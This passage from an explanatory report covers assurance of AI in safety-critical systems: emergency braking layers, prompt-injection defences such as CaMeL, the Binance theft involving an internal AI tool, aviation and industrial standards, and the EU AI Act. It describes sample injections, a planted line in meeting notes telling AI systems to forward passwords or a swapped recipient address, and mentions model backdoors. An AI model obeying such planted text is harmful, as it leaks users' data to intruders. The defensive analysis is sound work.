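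The obvious remedy is a sensor that needs no learned interpretation. A radar can work out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo that returns after 0.4 microseconds came from an object 60 metres away. Automatic emergency braking can use that distance in the same kind of stopping-distance formula as the truck uses. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance for this kind of braking in a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour. They call such a set a micro-ODD, after "operational design domain", the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work.

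A guard this crude has drawbacks, as they acknowledge. It brakes hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough, it can react to harmless objects or cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about other dangers. A car could carry several emergency systems for different conditions, but it would then need a way to recognise which conditions apply. That would probably be another learned model, though with an easier task.

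Their main proposal is to put another layer between the driving software and the emergency brake. The driving software might, for example, classify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The emergency system would eventually register an obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer with its own learned model, built to be simpler and different, might register an unidentified object much earlier and have the car change lanes as a precaution. Nobody can give strong assurance for the middle layer either, but it needs less, because it only has to make emergencies rarer and the braking system still deals with those that remain.

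Getting such layers to work together is difficult in practice. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing her classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted where she was going. The human operator was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car during automated driving, partly to stop it from interfering with the test software.

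For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reversing how cars perceive. Today's systems mostly go from the camera image to a list of objects. Under predictive processing, which many researchers believe is how human perception works, the car would keep a running model of the road, predict its next sensor readings, and correct the model when the actual readings differ. A small mismatch would lead to a small correction, while a large one, such as a lorry that vanishes between two frames, would trigger a slower and more careful process. This should help with momentary errors like those in Tempe. It seems less promising against an attacker who has put stickers on a stop sign, because a sign the car never recognised would not contradict any prediction.

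So for ordinary driving, designers can offer strong assurance against a few kinds of crash. The rest of the safety case has to rely on the learned models' past performance, which is limited evidence.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

A language-model agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions planted in a document, which makes prompt injection possible. A guard that tries to recognise planted instructions will also miss some. The alternative is to design the system so that planted instructions can do little even when the model follows them.

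Ordinary permissions help, but they suit agents poorly because the access an agent needs changes with each task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. But it may already have read text written by strangers, so it can no longer be trusted to decide which permissions it needs.

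Deciding where to apply the rules is also hard. Many agents work by clicking on a screen, and a rule about a click's position means very little. One system, ceLLMate, applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, because a message shows what a click will do.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best worked-out design of this type. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. If a user asks it to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, it works roughly as follows:

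1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step involves making sense of the notes, it passes them to the quarantined model, which can return an answer but has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and carries the labels along as the program combines the pieces.
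4. Before any step with outside effects, it checks the labels against a written policy. One such policy is that a document may go only to people who already have permission to read it. If the check fails, it stops or asks the user.

An intruder might add a line to the notes telling AI systems to forward all the user's passwords. The quarantined model may well obey, but it can only return a strange answer. The program has no step that fetches passwords, and nothing in the notes can add one. A cleverer intruder would replace Bob's address with another. The program would then try to send the right document to the wrong person, but the label check would stop it. An earlier design by Simon Willison also used two models, but it had no labels, so it would have let that email through.

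AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing email, booking travel and making payments. CaMeL completed 77% of them with its guarantees in force, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. For an agent with access to a bank account, the added security seems worth the lower completion rate and extra computation.

The design makes some of the lost tasks impossible. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the privileged model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. A more capable model would write better programs, but it would have the same problem here.

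CaMeL guarantees only that untrusted text can't add steps to the program or move data in ways the policy forbids. This depends on a correct interpreter and sensible policies. If the policies are too strict, users are constantly asked for approval and may start clicking yes without reading. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program loads a web page once for every unpaid bill, the page's owner can work out how many unpaid bills there are.

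The design also does not protect the content of an answer from manipulation. A fraudulent invoice could still cause the quarantined model to describe a payment as routine, and CaMeL would pass that description unchanged to the bank's managers.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first report:

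- In June an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets.
- In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding exercise that contained malicious code.
- On October 20 they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. On one of these they found permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software ready to run on a company's servers.
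- Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and start the theft.

Nothing Binance has published supports calling this attack prompt injection. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, whose headline figure is probably in Australian dollars, notes that the company did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in the tool, but the statement it quotes refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". The attackers may have tricked a model, altered the software around it, or sent it commands from an authorised computer, in which case the model could have worked exactly as intended.

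In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the AI tool was the only new element. The rest, including the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, was familiar and did not require a model.

Even these few facts raise the problem of delegated authority. When a company lets an AI tool act on its engineers' computers, the tool has some of the engineers' authority, and anyone who can command the tool can use that authority. A better-behaved model would not necessarily help, because a command from a real employee's computer looks legitimate. The company would have to limit what the tool can do, regardless of who commands it.

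*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes what such limits could look like. In its design, ordinary software treats everything a model produces as a proposal and decides whether to carry it out. Each permission specifies a tool, the resources the tool may touch, how long the permission lasts and whether a person must approve each use, and it can be withdrawn at any time. The paper reports no measurements, and its design mostly applies old security advice to agents. Under rules like these, a tool that helps engineers with their laptops would have no standing permission to run commands on a machine that can deploy software to the wallet servers. Whether the rules would have stopped this theft depends on details Binance has not released. The attackers had other ways of moving between machines, and the final step used stolen credentials.

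Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). It also covered its customers' losses from emergency funds and its own treasury. This is an expensive example of the recovery strategy, which can replace lost money but cannot undo deaths. The company has hired outside firms to audit its systems. Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) reports that Binance has not said when the audits will finish.

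## What do standards, regulators and laws require?

Binance was largely free to decide how much authority its AI tools had, but an aircraft maker must convince a regulator that its software is safe before it can sell the aircraft. The established rules assume that people wrote the software and can account for every part of it. Regulators and standards bodies are now working out what evidence to accept for learned models instead.

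### Accounting for every line

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent called ED-12C. US and European regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that software complies with their regulations, though the standard is not itself a law.

Engineers start with what the system must do and break this down into finer requirements, until a programmer can write the code without further information. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement. The engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which they call structural coverage. The coverage they need depends on how much harm a failure could do:

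| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Each condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | No coverage requirement |

Suppose a program must warn the crew when the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up:

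warn = low and (wheels up or flaps up)

At level C, a single test that triggers the warning might run every statement. Level B also needs a test that doesn't trigger it. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four:

| Low | Wheels up | Flaps up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
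| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two tests differ only in height, the first and third only in the wheels, and the last two only in the flaps. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the first test would have failed, but a test with all three conditions true would still have passed.

Coverage can also reveal code that nobody can account for. If the tests cover every requirement but some lines never run, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the lines shouldn't be there. A backdoor that opens when the input contains a secret 64-bit number could go undetected through centuries of random testing. But the coverage report would show that the instructions behind it had never run, and its author would have to explain them.

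### Full coverage from one picture

A neural network runs the same few lines of code for every neuron, and with ReLU the only decision in them is whether the weighted sum is below zero. Almost any picture makes some of these sums positive and others negative, so a single test can exercise every line and both outcomes of the decision, which is full coverage even at level A. The result would be the same if the weights were random or contained a backdoor, because coverage measures only which code ran, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

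DO-178C also has rules for data files, under which engineers check that the values are correct. But nobody can say what value a particular neural network weight should have.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test switches on. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests generated to raise neuron coverage found fewer faults. One reason to doubt the measure is that it doesn't account for combinations of neurons. A few tests might switch each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network on and off, but the network's advice depends on which neurons are on together.

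### What aviation would accept instead

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering association, has been working on this problem since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the gap analysis with which the committee began, explains why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented to the US regulator, identifies two assumptions that learned models break: that people can follow the design, and that the code can be traced to the system's requirements.

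The committee's draft standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, relies instead on requirements for the model's measured performance, the quality of its data and the process that produced it. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes functions above level C, whose failure could do more harm.

The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also roughly matches what testing can show. DO-178C assigns no failure rates to software, but aviation regulators generally want failures with level C effects to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours of realistic testing without such a failure would support that rate, and 100 copies running in parallel could complete those hours in about four months. No feasible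 test could come close to confirming the target for failures that destroy an aircraft, which is less than one in a billion flight hours.

The first edition leaves out information security, so developers will have to deal with poisoned data and adversarial inputs under other rules. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but one ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of December 31, 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for guidance on applying it.

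In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07. It followed them in June 2026 with draft technical guidance, which EASA (2026) says adds coverage of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations with no person present. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

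In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says developers should show that a model works safely within stated operating conditions, and how they selected and labelled its data. They should also supply explanations, but only at a level "fit for the safety and operational context". For example, a pilot might need to know why a system recommends a diversion, but not how its neurons produced the recommendation.

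*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists safety risk mitigation as one of the four building blocks of EASA's approach. EASA included it because developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough, and then have to reduce the remaining risk in another way, such as runtime assurance.

EASA's test for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work is much like the test for whether a component belongs to a trusted computing base. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without verifying it, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk.

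The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, regardless of their performance or safeguards.

### Factories, cars and nuclear plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for equipment that keeps machinery and industrial plants safe, sets four safety integrity levels. A protective function that acts only on demand may fail up to once in ten demands at level 1, but less than once in 10,000 at level 4. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for design mistakes the way they can for worn-out parts, so the standard also rates how suitable software methods are at each level. It advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

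A companion report on AI from January 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more flexible and offers advice rather than requirements. It classifies AI techniques by whether developers can meet the existing standards with them, can make up for the gaps with other methods, or have no adequate methods known to them. It also considers how directly the AI can affect the safety function. A model that decides when to shut down a furnace needs much stronger evidence than one that schedules the furnace's work and cannot affect the shutdown system. For the scheduling model, engineers mainly have to show that it stays separate from the shutdown system.

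Rules for cars rely more on argument. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, requires an assurance case, which links evidence to a claim about safety. Philip Koopman, who objected to relying on road tests, led its writing. The standard leaves the design and the number of test miles to developers, but they must state their assumptions, have an independent assessor examine the case, and collect data in service that could prove those assumptions wrong. If a case assumes that the car loses sight of a pedestrian at most once in a million encounters, and the fleet does so ten times as often, the case has failed even if nobody has been hurt. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, likewise calls for an argument that covers an AI component's data, training, testing and monitoring on the road.

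Engineers working under these rules still have very strict targets. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), an architect of driver-assistance systems describes aiming for one failure in 100 million hours. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target, so most of the case for its safety has to rest on other evidence.

A safety case, the argument that a system is safe, can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assessor has even fewer ways to check such an assumption about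 a learned model.

Nuclear regulators have been cautious about AI. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper that sets no binding requirements. In it they ask developers to consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and to design the rest of the plant with such failures in mind. Britain's regulator already expects evidence that safety software was developed to a very high standard and, separately, that independent checks, including statistical tests, support confidence in it. A learned model can go through the statistical tests like any other program, but evidence of high-standard development is harder to supply, because the usual practices rely on a design that reviewers can read.

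### Power stations and waterworks

The computers that run pumps, valves and generators are called operational technology. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partners in five other countries, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that operators should first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If AI does control equipment, a person should normally be able to intervene, and the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

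Much of the advice is to limit what the AI can reach. For instance, a plant can send its sensor readings out to a model without giving the model a connection back into the plant. An attacker who took over the model could then give the operators bad advice but could not open a valve.

Bad advice can still do harm, so the agencies ask operators to learn how often a model is wrong and to compare its false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 1% of generators are about to fail in any month, and a model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 generators, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is real. Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore every alarm.

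The agencies recognise that having a person in charge is not enough. When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices it, and staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant without it. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. They also recommend models that people can interpret where possible, but leave open whether current explanation tools are good enough for this work. So they ask operators to know when a model is likely to fail, but do not require them to understand how it works before using it.

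Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the form of human oversight should depend on the complexity of the task and on the risk and severity of failure. They warn that AI performs poorly when one failure sets off others in ways its training did not cover. Operators would also have the least time to take over in those conditions.

Governments lack good information about where infrastructure operators use AI. According to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, there is no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects the resilience of essential services. RAND Europe is developing one with the UK AI Security Institute, starting with energy and water. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the industry association techUK asks the British government to map where operators use AI and who is responsible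 for it, and to help set criteria for when decisions made with AI need extra safeguards.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) urge US federal and state governments and businesses to act now. They want infrastructure operators to apply established practices for making technology resilient before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. They cite the precedent of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed them to attacks they still struggle to handle. They also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, because data centres need electricity and water. If a grid operator relied on a model in a data centre, a blackout that cut the data centre's power would make the model unavailable when the operator needed it.

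### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component, so the requirements would usually not apply to a learned model that detects intruders on a waterworks' computer network.

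Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. Three of the duties bear most directly on whether anyone understands the system:

- **Transparency.** The organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must receive instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks.
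- **Accuracy.** The system must be accurate enough for its purpose and perform consistently, and the instructions must state how accurate it is.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

None of this requires anyone to explain how a model's weights produce an answer. A waterworks could lawfully use an opaque model if the developer had measured the model's errors, described its limits and given staff a way to override it. The security duty similarly requires only measures that suit the risk. It does not require a promise that the model contains no backdoor, which no developer of a large model could honestly make.

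The EU AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role, but excludes critical infrastructure from this right. Developers of infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance, so the law does not guarantee that an outside auditor will examine the model.

These duties do not apply yet. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament voted in June to postpone them. The rules for standalone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. The rules for AI used as a safety component in products with their own EU safety laws apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but their regulators must take its requirements into account when writing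 new rules, which is why EASA drew up NPA 2025-07.

### Lives lost to delay

Strict rules can lead to deaths by keeping out a component that would have prevented them. EASA says that some AI applications improve safety in ways conventional methods cannot. PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean, may be one of them. It uses a learned model to spot gliders, birds and parachutes. Many existing traffic-avoidance systems depend on radio signals from other aircraft, so they cannot detect a glider that sends none. A rule that every weight in a model must trace to a requirement would keep PilotEye out of the cockpit.

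The level C route is meant to allow such products to be approved. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was seeking approval at that level, had completed two of four regulatory audits and expected to finish by the end of the year. PilotEye was still in certification that October. AOPA, a US pilots' association, describes PilotEye as a backup to existing systems, which makes approval easier to justify. If it misses a glider, a pilot who has kept looking out of the window is no worse off than without it.

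The choice is harder when a learned model replaces something. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared policies for self-driving cars. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but someone has to show that the cars are 10% safer. With about one death per 100 million miles, it would take about 27 billion miles and 250 deaths to distinguish a difference that small from chance. Injuries are more common, so counting them would give an answer sooner, but it would reveal little about a flaw that an attacker could trigger in every car at once.

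Regulators can also let reliance grow as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

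If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious mistake, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of serious mistakes. If there are still none after 500, the limit is 0.6%. These limits are far too weak for a drug that could kill, and they assume that the physician would notice a mistake and not just approve what the system proposes. The pilot is reasonable mainly because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects, and ordinary software can enforce the list.

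The weekly sample is the weakest stage. If the system issued 200 prescriptions a week and the physician checked ten, a single dangerous prescription would have a 5% chance of being checked. The physician would probably notice a common fault within weeks, but would have to rely on patients to report a rare one.
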